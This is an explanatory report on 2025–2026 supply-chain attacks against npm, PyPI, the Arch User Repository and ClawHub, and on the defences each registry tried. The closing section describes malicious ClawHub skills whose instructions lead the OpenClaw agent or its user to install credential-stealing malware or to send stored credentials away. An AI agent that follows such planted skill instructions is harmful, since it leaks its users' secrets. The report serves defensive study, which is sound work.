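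Eriksen saw alerts in Aikido's monitoring and told Junon about an hour after the first bad release. The attackers had changed the login details and the password reset did not work, so Junon had to contact npm through its public help form and could not get back into his account for nearly 12 hours. A colleague who co-maintained some of the packages could publish clean versions over the bad ones but, as Junon understood it, could not remove them.

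Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions stayed up. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives about two hours, from 13:16 to roughly 15:15 UTC. According to fasterthanli.me, the malicious code of one package, simple-swizzle, was still on npm's website at 17:11, and npm told Junon at 17:19 that it was working on removal. The advisory says only that npm removed debug over the course of the day. Wiz's window seems to end when Junon acknowledged the attack, and at least one package stayed up for nearly two hours after that.

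JFrog, another security company, estimated that people downloaded the malicious versions about 2.6 million times. Wiz found the malicious code in at least 10% of the company cloud systems it monitors. The attackers reportedly stole very little money, and Wiz thought the main harm was the time companies spent checking their systems. Eriksen attributed the limited damage to luck, since the attackers could have used the same access to deliver code that stole passwords from servers. Copies also remained in companies' private registries after the malicious versions were removed from npm, so on September 13 Junon published clean releases with higher version numbers to replace them.

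### LiteLLM and Telnyx

In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx's, on PyPI. LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, and Telnyx's package connects programs to the company's telephone services. PyPI's engineers traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had already compromised and that exposed a publishing token. A publishing token is a secret string that lets software upload releases without anyone logging in.

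The malware ran on installation, collected passwords, keys and files, and sent them to the attackers. PyPI published its own timings, and Datadog Security Labs lists the dates and versions.

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 24, 2026 | March 27, 2026 |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 |
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
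| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

The malicious LiteLLM versions had over 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more credible because, by PyPI's estimate, LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have brought only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had fetched the newest version.

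PyPI's engineers estimated from the same numbers that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and took the newest release. Users whose lock file named an earlier version were safe.

Checking the name would not have helped in either case because, as Datadog stressed, the attackers had compromised the real projects. A careful user would have found the correct spelling, the usual publisher, a long history and millions of downloads. Popularity makes a package look safe, but it also gives attackers more reason to take over its publisher's account. A scope is no better protection once an attacker controls its owner's account, and Wiz's list of malicious versions from September 2025 includes the scoped package @duckdb/node-api.

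Malware on a developer's machine can steal publishing tokens, which attackers can use to infect the developer's own packages and steal more tokens from developers who install them. Shai-Hulud, a worm that reached npm on September 14, 2025, spread this way automatically, and GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. A successor, ChainDrop, appeared in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave Aikido's higher count on the same day. Some attackers work for governments. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*, reported that Amazon attributed four npm attacks to a North Korean group.

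### Stronger logins

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the beginning of 2024. A second factor stops an attacker who has only a password, but it did not protect Junon, because someone fooled by a fake page will type in a one-time code as readily as a password. A hardware security key prevents this because its response is valid only for the real site's address, so a look-alike page can't collect a usable one.

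Later that September, GitHub promised in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) to move npm users from one-time codes to this kind of login. It also planned to limit publishing tokens to seven days. In July 2026, npm began to phase out the most sensitive uses of tokens that let software publish without a second factor, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026).

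Since June 2026, npm has also blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, according to GitHub (2026). The pause gives the real owner time to notice and respond. It might not have protected Junon's packages, because he believes his account's email address never changed, and the attackers had a working one-time code, so they may not have needed a recovery code.

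Better logins also don't stop an author who turns against the users. Jia Tan could have used a hardware key for every release of xz and still added the backdoor.

### Publishing from a build service

The LiteLLM attackers needed a token that stayed valid long enough to steal and use. Trusted publishing removes the need for such tokens. The author tells the registry once which code repository and automated release job may publish the package. When the job runs, the build service sends the registry proof of the job's identity, and the registry issues a credential that expires soon after. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the attacks. It works only with certain large build services, so authors who publish by other means still need tokens or a manual login.

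Trusted publishing also helps with detection. If a project that has always published from its build service releases a version uploaded with a token, users and researchers have reason to investigate, and GitHub reports that they do.

An attacker who controls the release job doesn't need to steal a token, as the TanStack attack showed in May 2026. In June, GitHub changed its build service so that jobs started by outsiders can no longer alter the stored files that release jobs use. It also stopped one of the most common ways for outsiders' code to run in such jobs. These changes block the route used against TanStack, but attackers have since found others. *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a November attack that abused release jobs.

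LiteLLM suffered a second attack. On October 21, 2026, its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and could load more tools for controlling the machine. LiteLLM (2026) reported that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, and acknowledged that the improvements made after March had not prevented the attack.

Provenance has the same limit. It would expose a package built from a different repository or uploaded from a private machine, but a compromised package can still have valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reported another such npm package, four months after TanStack's. A user who treats a provenance badge as a sign of safety could be worse off than one who ignores it.

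In May 2026, npm added staged publishing, which lets a release job upload a new version but withholds it from users until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. PyPI recommends a similar approval step within GitHub's build service. Such approval would stop many attacks that use only a stolen token or a hijacked release job, provided that the maintainer checks the release before approving it. Both measures are optional. The approver is still the author, or whoever has taken over the author's login, so staged publishing strengthens the first approval point without adding a second.

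### Quarantine and malware scanners

PyPI can quarantine a project suspected of containing malware, which stops people from installing it while administrators investigate. Quarantine is easy to reverse, unlike deletion, so administrators can act before they are certain. They quarantined LiteLLM after 13 user reports. PyPI's software quarantined Telnyx automatically after enough reports from trusted users, whose reports carry extra weight. Telnyx's malicious versions still stayed up for over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. Quarantine limits the damage once somebody notices an attack, but the earliest users have already installed the malware by then.

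GitHub scans every version on npm, but a person confirms each detection before the company removes a package, because of the number of false alarms. If a registry automatically blocked every suspicious upload before release, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless packages would block about 300 legitimate releases a day at a volume of 30,000 packages. The number of malicious packages is also in the hundreds, so about half of all blocked packages could be harmless even if the scanner never missed a malicious one.

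In interviews, PyPI's administrators told researchers that even a 0.01% false-positive rate was too high. At npm's volume, that rate would mean three wrong blocks a day. The researchers then tested several existing tools, including PyPI's own malware checks, and measured false-positive rates from 15% to 97%. The best tool would have blocked about 4,500 legitimate npm packages a day. PyPI started a scanning pilot in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because false alarms overwhelmed it. Vu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in tests on Linux packages and noted that administrators judged the tools unsuitable for their own use.

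The administrators' limit is strict because a wrong block may hold up an urgent security fix, and the volunteer who wrote the package has to dispute the block with the registry's small staff. A missed malicious package does less damage than it seems, because security companies also scan the registry and may report it within hours. Scanners have improved since those tests, but GitHub still has a person confirm what they find.

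### Limits on install scripts

npm version 12, released on July 8, 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer has allowed them for that project. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block includes the automatic compilation of packages that contain low-level code, even if they have no explicit script. Developers who need such packages must approve their scripts. pnpm, an alternative package manager for the same registry, made the same change in January 2025.

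Turning off scripts was not enough to prevent code from running during installation. A dependency can come from a git repository instead of the registry. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes how a settings file in such a repository could make npm run an attacker's program in place of git, even with scripts disabled. Version 12 therefore also refuses dependencies from git and other remote addresses by default. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes further optional limits on local files and folders.

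These limits on install scripts slow worms like Shai-Hulud, because the malware can't steal tokens from every machine that merely installs a package. They don't stop code that runs when someone uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of downloads that ran its malicious code at runtime and so needed no install script. The code in Junon's packages didn't need one either, since it ran in the browsers of people visiting a finished website. These limits would matter even less for agent skills, whose danger often lies in the written instructions.

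### Cooldowns

A cooldown would have protected users in both main cases here, since the registries removed the malicious versions within a day. If a developer sets a cooldown of three days, the package manager installs the newest version that is at least three days old. Willison (2026) lists when several package managers added the option, and others have since changed their defaults.

| Tool | Cooldown available | Default in late 2026 |
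|---|---|---|
| npm | Since February 2026 | Off |
| pnpm | Yes | 24 hours, since April 2026 |
| pip (Python) | Since January 2026 | Off |
| uv (Python) | Relative periods since December 2025 | Off |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service | Yes | Three days, since July 2026 |

Support for the setting is uneven in other languages. It was still only a proposal for Go and Dart when Andrew Nesbitt wrote *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Nesbitt also found at least ten different names for the setting, so a company that uses several languages has to configure each language's tools separately.

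The main evidence for cooldowns comes from William Woodruff, a developer who works on Python packaging security. In November 2025 he examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that defenders had usually detected them less than a week after exploitation began. He estimated that a cooldown of a week or two would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. Willison (2025) quotes him as conceding that cooldowns won't stop every attack, but do stop most of the high-visibility ones that affect many users.

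That estimate depends on the sample. Woodruff chose well-known attacks, and malware that goes undetected for months is less likely to become well known. He did include xz, but a week's wait would not have stopped that backdoor, which was public for about five weeks before Freund found it. Attackers can also write code that does nothing until the usual waiting period has passed, although a scanner might still recognise it.

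The other drawback of a cooldown is that it delays security fixes. Dependabot avoids this by opening security updates immediately, and PyPI's engineers advise anyone using a cooldown to scan separately for known vulnerabilities. A developer can also override the wait for a single package.

### Paterson's case for an upload queue

In April 2026 Cal Paterson, a software developer, argued in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on other people being harmed. If one user waits three days before installing a new release, the people who did not wait act as unpaid testers, because they install any malware first and everyone else learns from what happens to them. Paterson accepted that this helps the individual but objected to making it standard practice.

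He also thought cooldowns were impractical, because every package manager has to add the feature and every project has to turn it on. Even a careful developer can bypass a cooldown by accident, since one set for a single project doesn't apply when the developer runs `pip install litellm` elsewhere on the same machine. In March, that command could have been enough to install the malware.

Paterson instead proposes separating publishing from distribution. Authors would still send releases to the registry, but the registry would hold each one for some days before distributing it, so a thief with a stolen credential could no longer reach users within minutes. Meanwhile, outside companies could scan the files, anyone could read the changes from the previous version, and volunteers could test the release. The registry would also notify all of the package's maintainers. In most takeovers the whole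 release is unauthorised, so this notice alone might expose the attack. Everyone would get this protection without configuring anything.

Paterson expected people to ask who would pay. He answered that Debian runs a queue with volunteers, that Microsoft owns npm, and that the Python Software Foundation had recently received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for this kind of security. Registries could also charge companies for a faster human review.

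In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts Woodruff's reply that Paterson was broadly right but wrong about who finds the malware. Security companies compete to detect it first, and they examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them. Woodruff had also answered an earlier objection that cooldowns would stop working if everybody used them, pointing out that some people will always want the newest version. He agreed that an upload queue would be preferable but thought it would be hard to take away the instant distribution that developers now expect.

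The record partly supports each of them. A security company's monitoring found the attack on Junon's packages, and outside researchers found the one on TanStack's. In the LiteLLM case, PyPI credited reports from concerned users, the people Paterson worries about. Companies that look for malware on their own initiative probably find most crude attacks. People may notice a subtle attack only when they use the software for real work, and in that case a queue with few testers could release it undetected.

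Debian is also a weaker precedent than Paterson suggests. The wait he cites does not apply to users of unstable, and Freund was one of them when he found the xz backdoor. Debian therefore relies on early users to catch problems, much as cooldowns do, except that people who run unstable have chosen to take the risk. Paterson's volunteer testers would also have chosen it, but a registry would need enough of them to cover millions of packages.

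Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if maintainers can skip the queue for an urgent security fix, an attacker with a maintainer's login can skip it too. One reader suggested requiring an official vulnerability number for each fast release, and another objected that anyone can obtain one. The first replied that an attacker would not want to draw so much attention to a malicious upload. A developer of small libraries objected to the queue itself, because updating three or four packages that depend on one another could mean waiting for each in turn.

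One proposed compromise would deliver a new version immediately to anyone who requests it by version number, while ordinary updates wait. Another reader observed that an upload queue would then be a cooldown that the registry turns on for everybody. This seems the best form of the idea because it protects people who have never heard of cooldowns, and those who take new releases early do so knowingly. As of April 2026, neither PyPI nor any similar registry had announced plans for a queue. npm's staged publishing separates uploading from distribution, but it has no waiting period and leaves the release decision to the maintainer.

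Paterson applied the same reasoning to agent skills. He runs Soapstones, a public collection where AI agents record how to carry out tasks such as checking the weather. Each upload is held until moderators have checked it for attacks and the owner of the agent that wrote it has checked it for passwords or other secrets the model may have included by mistake. A moderator can read a page of instructions in a few minutes, so this is feasible for a small collection. At npm's rate of 30,000 uploads a day, reviewing each for three minutes would take 1,500 hours a day.

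## Arch Linux: official repositories and the open AUR

Debian and npm serve different users and hold different software, so a difference in their security records could have many causes. Arch Linux allows a closer comparison because the same users install packages from two collections. Trusted packagers maintain the official repositories, while anyone with an account can post to the Arch User Repository (AUR). In 2026 attackers put malware into more than 1,500 AUR packages, but the attack did not affect the official repositories.

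### Two collections for the same users

Arch's package manager, pacman, installs prebuilt packages from the official repositories, where only a limited group of verified people can upload. An AUR package is a build script, called a PKGBUILD, that specifies where to download a program and how to turn it into a package pacman can install. It may come with an install file, whose commands pacman runs with full administrator rights. Arch supplies no single tool for finding, building, installing and updating AUR packages, but many people use helpers written by other developers, such as yay and paru.

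People go to the AUR for software that the official repositories lack, such as proprietary programs and test versions. In mid-June 2026 it had 107,405 packages and 141,968 registered users, according to Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Blocks New AUR Registrations Amid Malware Cleanup*. ArchWiki, the project's documentation site, invites unsure authors to ask for a public review before they post, but this is optional. Moderators can delete a package afterwards and, according to Arch developer Witschel (2022), have the final say on which packages may stay.

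AUR maintainers often lose interest in a package. They can give it up, or another user can ask the moderators to declare it orphaned. A moderator can accept the request only after 14 days, and ArchWiki's guidance is to check first that the maintainer has neither updated the package nor commented on it in that time. When the 2026 attacks began, any registered user could adopt an orphaned package without being vetted and immediately publish new build instructions under its old name. Debian, by contrast, requires an adopter to have upload rights or a sponsor. About one in eight AUR packages was orphaned in June.

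An attacker who adopts an orphaned package gains its existing users without having to steal a password or use a misspelled name. Privacy Guides' *Around 1,500 AUR Packages Compromised with "Rootkit-Like" Malware* (2026) explains that the package keeps its name, history and users' trust when control changes hands. An AUR helper then offers the attacker's version as an ordinary update. *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository* (corbet, 2018) relayed a report of an earlier case, in which a user called xeactor altered an orphaned package, acroread, to download and run a script from a remote site.

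### The June takeovers

On June 11, 2026, a user reported in darthvader's *multiple malicious AUR updates* (2026), a thread on Arch's forum, that they had just received emails about malicious updates to eight packages they had once worked on. New accounts with random names had taken over the packages. The programs themselves were unchanged, but each package now had an install file that used npm to fetch four npm packages, one of which, atomic-lockfile, was malicious.

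The malware stole logins and VPN profiles and communicated over Tor, a network that conceals where traffic goes. It also included a rootkit, a component that hides malware from the machine's owner. The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets* noted that the rootkit, which early coverage had emphasized, loaded only if the malware already had administrator rights. Anyone who had run the malware with those rights needed to reinstall the whole system, because removing the package was not enough.

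npm replaced atomic-lockfile with a harmless placeholder around midday UTC on June 12. The attackers meanwhile moved to another malicious package, js-digest, installed through an npm alternative called bun, and then to a third. News reports at first put the number of affected AUR packages at about 400. A volunteer who searched a public copy of the AUR for js-digest found more than 850, even though moderators were already deleting them. By the end of June 12, Arch packager Jonathan Grotelüschen had linked to a list of over 1,500 and announced that the team had deleted every malicious change it knew of. FOSS Force (2026) reported this as, in effect, an all-clear.

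The all-clear was premature. It's FOSS's *Arch Linux Pulls the Plug on New AUR Registrations After Malware Flood* describes a batch of about 50 packages the next day, in which the attackers had split the word "bun" into separate letters so that a text search would miss it. On June 14, another user used a small language model on his own computer to find a more heavily disguised batch. In *Atomic Arch*, Coughlan (2026) later put the total at more than 1,900 packages adopted between June 9 and 17.

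Arch had briefly stopped new registrations on June 11, then reopened them behind Anubis, software that makes automated visits require more computing power. According to an LWN passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion *AURpocalypse now* (jwilk, 2026), the attackers could still create accounts. On June 15 Arch announced that it had closed registrations again, and the moderators finally got ahead of the attack.

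According to the summary of LWN's article in LinuxBot's *AURpocalypse now*, nobody established how many users had installed the malware. Coughlan points out that packages still in use listed many of these orphans as dependencies, so people could install abandoned software without knowing it. The moderators removed the malicious changes from the packages' histories, which protected new users but made it harder for existing ones to find out whether they had installed a bad version. In musdus' *Official feed of AUR packages deleted for malware?* (2026), the developer of a detection tool asked in August for an official list of removed packages, but a forum administrator doubted that one existed.

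### The July wave and the upload freeze

Arch reopened registrations on July 13 after making email verification compulsory, according to OpenNET (2026). Fikar, in *AUR opět s malware, zákaz adopce balíčků*, called the changes small and evidently ineffective. An attacker can create email addresses almost as easily as accounts.

The second wave began 16 days later, on July 29, with a package called openconnect-sso. The attackers again adopted orphaned packages, but changed the scripts to download unfamiliar program files. When moderators banned their accounts, the attackers continued from new ones. Braincap reports that the malware spread to over 200 packages and stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services. It could also use stolen login keys to reach other machines.

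On July 30 Robin Candau of Arch's operations team announced that nobody could adopt packages for the time being. Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* noted that existing maintainers could still update theirs. By August 2 Arch had frozen uploads as well, which stopped those updates too, according to Gridinsoft's *Arch Freezes AUR Pushes After Malware Wave* (2026).

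During the freeze, Arch's own package maintainers could still upload and were preparing new protections before a full reopening, according to a user in ViGA-FR's *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error* (2026). Ordinary contributors had to wait until about August 11, when one of them reported being able to upload again. Nobody in the thread mentioned any new rules. If Arch did attach conditions to the reopening, they did not prevent one account from uploading malicious packages in bulk two months later.

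### Lookalikes of yay and paru

That account, marchos1as, did not need to adopt existing packages because it could post new ones. On October 13, a user warned Arch's mailing list that it had posted packages with names resembling those of yay and paru. The warning's subject line referred to hundreds of packages. According to Markovic (2026), in *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware*, AUR maintainer Andreas Reichel examined one called yyay. It listed the same website and source archive as the real yay, so checking the program's origin would have revealed nothing wrong. The attacker had left the usual functions in the install file empty and put a command outside them, where a hurried reader might miss it. The command downloaded a script and ran it with administrator rights.

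Less than an hour after the warning, another AUR maintainer had banned the account and deleted its packages, but the packages had already been published. Limits on adoption would not have helped, because these were new packages. A reviewer who had to accept each new name, as in Debian's NEW queue, would have had a good chance of noticing yyay.

### Why the official repositories escaped

Neither Arch nor the press reported malware in the official repositories during these attacks, though Coughlan sensibly adds "as far as anyone can tell". The comparison is useful because the official repositories and the AUR differ mainly in who may upload. They serve many of the same people on the same operating system, and pacman installs the packages from both.

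That difference is enough to explain the attacks that took place. A stranger cannot adopt an official package by clicking a button, however many accounts they create, or add a misspelled copy of a popular one. We don't need to count incidents to see that the official repositories block both routes of attack.

The official repositories may owe the rest of their good record to the AUR. Someone who can take over thousands of orphaned AUR packages without permission has little reason to spend months winning the trust of Arch's packagers. These attackers targeted the AUR, and nothing suggests that they even tried the official repositories. The official collection is also smaller, so its maintainers have fewer packages to monitor. If Arch closed the AUR, some attackers would presumably turn to the official repositories, whose record could then get worse.

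The comparison also doesn't show how well Arch's packagers would detect malicious code from an upstream author. One commenter in jwilk's discussion claimed to know an Arch maintainer who rarely looks at upstream changes unless a build breaks. Another replied that auditing upstream code isn't a packager's job. The first remark is anonymous hearsay, but it fits what happened when Debian's maintainers imported the backdoored xz. Debian's stable release kept that backdoor off most servers, but Arch publishes new versions continuously and has no equivalent. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence for restricting who can upload, but they are very weak evidence that approved uploaders read the code carefully.

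### Whether users read the scripts

The AUR relies on its users to review what they install. Its home page warns that nobody has vetted the packages, and during the June attack Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* again told users to check every change to a PKGBUILD or install file. This should be easier than reviewing most software, because a PKGBUILD is often about a page long, closer in size to an agent skill than to a compression library. An AUR helper can also show the user only the changed lines.

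V1del, a moderator on Arch's forum, thought the June changes were easy to spot. V1del wrote in darthvader's thread that an install file should make a user pause if it does anything beyond printing a message. seth, a long-standing forum member who is not on the staff, went further in musdus' thread and wrote that even a superficial review would have caught every recent attack. The July scripts, for example, ran an undocumented program file.

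Darthvader disagreed about beginners, saying they would see nothing wrong in the June changes at a quick glance. Scripts often install a few npm packages, and the malicious name sat among ordinary ones. Both views can be right, because the change stood out to people who knew what an install file usually contains, and newcomers don't know that. The attackers also split "bun" into letters, which hides it from a search but makes the line look stranger to a human reader. This suggests that in June they worried more about moderators' searches than about users.

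The evidence on how many users read the scripts is anecdotal. One person in darthvader's thread admitted to having got "too used to not checking carefully". In August another described starting on Manjaro, a distribution based on Arch, and installing yay: "I didn't know to check anything". That user believed people on such distributions seldom check. A third had read scripts before installing packages but didn't know about adoption, and so could have received malware through an update. People who post on a forum after an attack are not a representative sample, and those who never read scripts may also never read the forum. But these accounts show two separate failures. Some users don't know that they are responsible for reviewing packages, and others review a package once and then trust its name.

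Users probably read the build scripts of official packages no more often than those of AUR packages. Ralf (2024) remarked on an Arch mailing list that hardly anyone will have looked at the PKGBUILD of even an important official package. This is tolerable in the official repositories because a trusted person has already handled the script, whereas in the AUR the author may be the only person who has read it.

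Helpers make it easier to skip the reading, since one command can update every AUR package on a machine, but they could also build in some protection. Since version 13, yay has let users write a rule that skips recent updates, in effect a cooldown. Such a rule could have kept many of the June updates off a machine until moderators had removed them. A user in jwilk's discussion pointed out that the rule applies only to upgrades, so it does not cover a package that someone installs for the first time, or that package's dependencies. It therefore would not have helped someone who typed "yyay" in October.

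Some projects no longer rely on their users or developers to be vigilant. Wallen reports in *KDE Linux Drops AUR* that KDE Linux, a distribution from the makers of the KDE desktop, removed the AUR from its build process over security concerns.

### Proposals for changing the AUR

On June 12, while the first attack was still under way, Sigma Twoja-Stara suggested on Arch's mailing list that the AUR become read-only until moderators had removed the malware and found a solution. Participants in the discussion of Twoja-Stara's *Proposal* (2026) suggested several alternatives, most of which quickly drew objections.

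| Proposal | Objection or limit |
|---|---|
| Freeze the whole AUR | Blocks honest maintainers, perhaps for weeks |
| Have moderators approve each adoption and its first change | An attacker can start with a harmless change |
| Require accounts to be 24 hours old to submit a package and seven days old to adopt one | An attacker can wait, or steal an older account |
| Hold newcomers' early changes for review, such as the first ten or those from the first 30 days | Moderators must review before publication |
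| Block scripts that name known malicious packages | Attackers can change the name faster than moderators can update the list |
| Limit or flag accounts that adopt many packages quickly | Attackers can use more accounts |

Moderators already decide whether to take a package away from its maintainer, so there is a strong case for having them approve adoptions too. A contributor called kleines Filmröllchen, who had adopted several packages, asked why giving a package to someone else should be automatic. The contributor would not have minded a manual process, but conceded that there might be too many adoptions for the moderators to handle.

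A patient attacker would get past this check by making a harmless first change. This tactic would be much less useful to someone who wanted 1,500 packages, because each would need its own request. A forum user later observed that a moderator might well have wondered why an unknown account was requesting many old, unrelated packages. Human approval would therefore have hindered the June and July attacks considerably, even if it did little against a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

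A seven-day waiting period would have helped less. Registrations had been open for 16 days when the July wave began, so an attacker who signed up in the first nine days could have completed the wait in time. The wait would have delayed the replacement accounts that followed each ban, unless the attacker had registered them in advance.

David Rankin, who proposed holding newcomers' changes for review, argued that this would take moderators no more time than removing malware and banning accounts afterwards. That is plausible during an attack, but in a quiet month moderators would spend time reading harmless changes when they would otherwise have little to clean up.

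Other users wanted trusted people to review everything. FOSS Force (2026) quotes a Reddit proposal to move popular packages into a separate repository where a trusted group would vet every update. In seth's *How (and not) to fix the AUR* (2026), a forum thread from the August freeze, seth replied that such plans would abolish the AUR, because trusted users who had to vet and sign all 100,000 packages could more easily write the packages themselves, and Arch would then just have a larger official repository.

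The AUR's figures support seth's objection to reviewing updates. Linuxiac recorded 5,575 updated packages in one week of June. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 280 hours, a week's full-time work for seven people. The attack and the clean-up may have inflated that total, but even half as many would be a lot for volunteers. The objection is much weaker if reviewers check only new packages and changes of maintainer. There were 273 new packages in the same week, roughly three times as many as Debian's reviewers handled, and reviewing them at the same pace would take about 14 hours. These two checks would cover the main routes that attackers used in 2026, in a small fraction of the time needed to read everything. New packages would no longer be published instantly, but updates from established maintainers would be.

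Some users would rather give each maintainer a separate namespace, as Fedora's Copr service does for its user-run repositories. A stranger could then publish another version of an abandoned package but could not inherit its users. Seth objected that people would have to choose among two dozen versions of the same program, and might stay on an abandoned one without noticing that everyone else had moved. Namespaces also wouldn't stop lookalike packages. Two months before the fake yay packages appeared, Seth had argued that focusing on the adoption of abandoned packages wouldn't stop lookalikes either, such as a misspelled copy of the Vivaldi browser.

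Seth's own plan was for the AUR to insert a few lines into each PKGBUILD that print a warning and stop the build until the user opens the file and deletes them. This would scare off people who never read the file, and seth thought attackers would lose interest once those people had gone. Seth acknowledged that the developers of helpers might automate the deletion. Even if they didn't, users could learn to delete the familiar lines and ignore the rest of the file.

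## ClawHub: an open skill registry with automated checks

The AUR depends on its users to read what they install, and many don't. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, is about as open to new publishers, but its operators use software to examine every release and attach a verdict. They introduced these checks in February 2026, after attackers had uploaded many malicious skills to the young registry.

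### OpenClaw and its skills

Programmer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw as a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through a messaging app. Willison called it the hottest project in AI on January 30, 2026, when it was two months old and had already been renamed twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. OpenClaw can run commands, change files and use the network. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that unless users isolate the agent, a security failure can affect practically the entire system.

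Users find most of their skills on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing shows the skill's owner, versions, files, download count and scan status. Most skills are only text. In a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills from May 2026, Koc and colleagues found that about 20% included any file besides SKILL.md, and 10% included code. Among skills with a clean verdict, the median SKILL.md had 3,955 characters, or roughly two pages. ClawHub also distributes plugins, which are code packages that extend OpenClaw and follow somewhat different rules.

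### Publishing rules at launch

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's documentation from that period, signed-in users could report a skill if they gave a reason, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill after more than three people reported it. Moderators could then restore or delete the skill and ban its publisher.

An attacker could satisfy the age rule by waiting a week or using an older account, as Arch users later pointed out about similar proposals for the AUR. Reports came too late for the first victims, and ClawHub hid a skill only after four people had reported it. Four accounts acting together could also get a legitimate skill hidden, although OpenClaw threatened to ban people who abused the reporting system.

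### Koi's audit and later counts

Koi, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. Underhill (2026) reported the results on February 3 in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. Koi (2026) wrote up the audit in the voice of "Alex", an OpenClaw agent that worked on it, and the human researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

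Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders, automatic updaters and similar products, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's. Their instructions looked professional but told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Since the malware was not in the skill's folder, a reviewer would have had to question the instruction or follow the link to detect it. Of the other six skills, which used different methods, two hid a backdoor in the middle of working code, and one posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

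Koi concluded that manual review can't keep up once a collection has more than 2,000 skills. Debian's record suggests that size alone is not the obstacle, since its volunteers reviewed more new packages than that in 2025, with one person doing most of the reviews. But ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to over 10,700 in about two weeks, or more than 500 a day, while Debian admits about 13 new packages a day.

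Later counts used different methods. Koi kept scanning and on February 16 raised its total to 824 malicious skills. For *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own scanner on skills from seven registries around March and checked the results by hand. Koc and colleagues report the verdicts of ClawHub's own software.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
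|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| February 16 | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Around March | Wang and colleagues | 37,858 from ClawHub | 230 | 0.6% |
| May 31 | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share of malicious skills could have fallen even if attackers were just as interested, because OpenClaw removed many malicious skills, honest authors added thousands of new skills, and each group defined "malicious" differently. Koi sells protection against malicious skills, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, although it published the names of all 341 skills it reported.

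Deleting a skill from ClawHub doesn't delete every copy either. OpenClaw keeps a public archive on GitHub of every version of ClawHub's skills, and Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious samples from the archive's history. In late March, the directory skills.sh still listed a skill that matched the ClawHavoc campaign, according to an audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026).

### From later scans to checks before release

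OpenClaw responded to the attacks by adding VirusTotal scans, as Underhill's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) reported on February 9. ClawHub computed a hash of each skill's files and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis, ClawHub sent the files for a new scan, which included a security summary by a language model. ClawHub approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scan every day.

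These scans ran after publication, so users could install a skill before its scan finished. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it acknowledged that a virus scanner won't recognise a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent do harm. OpenClaw therefore announced a collaboration in June 2026 with NVIDIA, which contributed SkillSpector, a scanner made for agent skills. By then, ClawHub was checking each release before listing it.

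OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes the current procedure. ClawHub checks that the publisher's token is valid for the chosen owner name, stores the release as pending and runs its security checks on those exact files. Nobody can find or install a pending release. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. Updates go through the same procedure.

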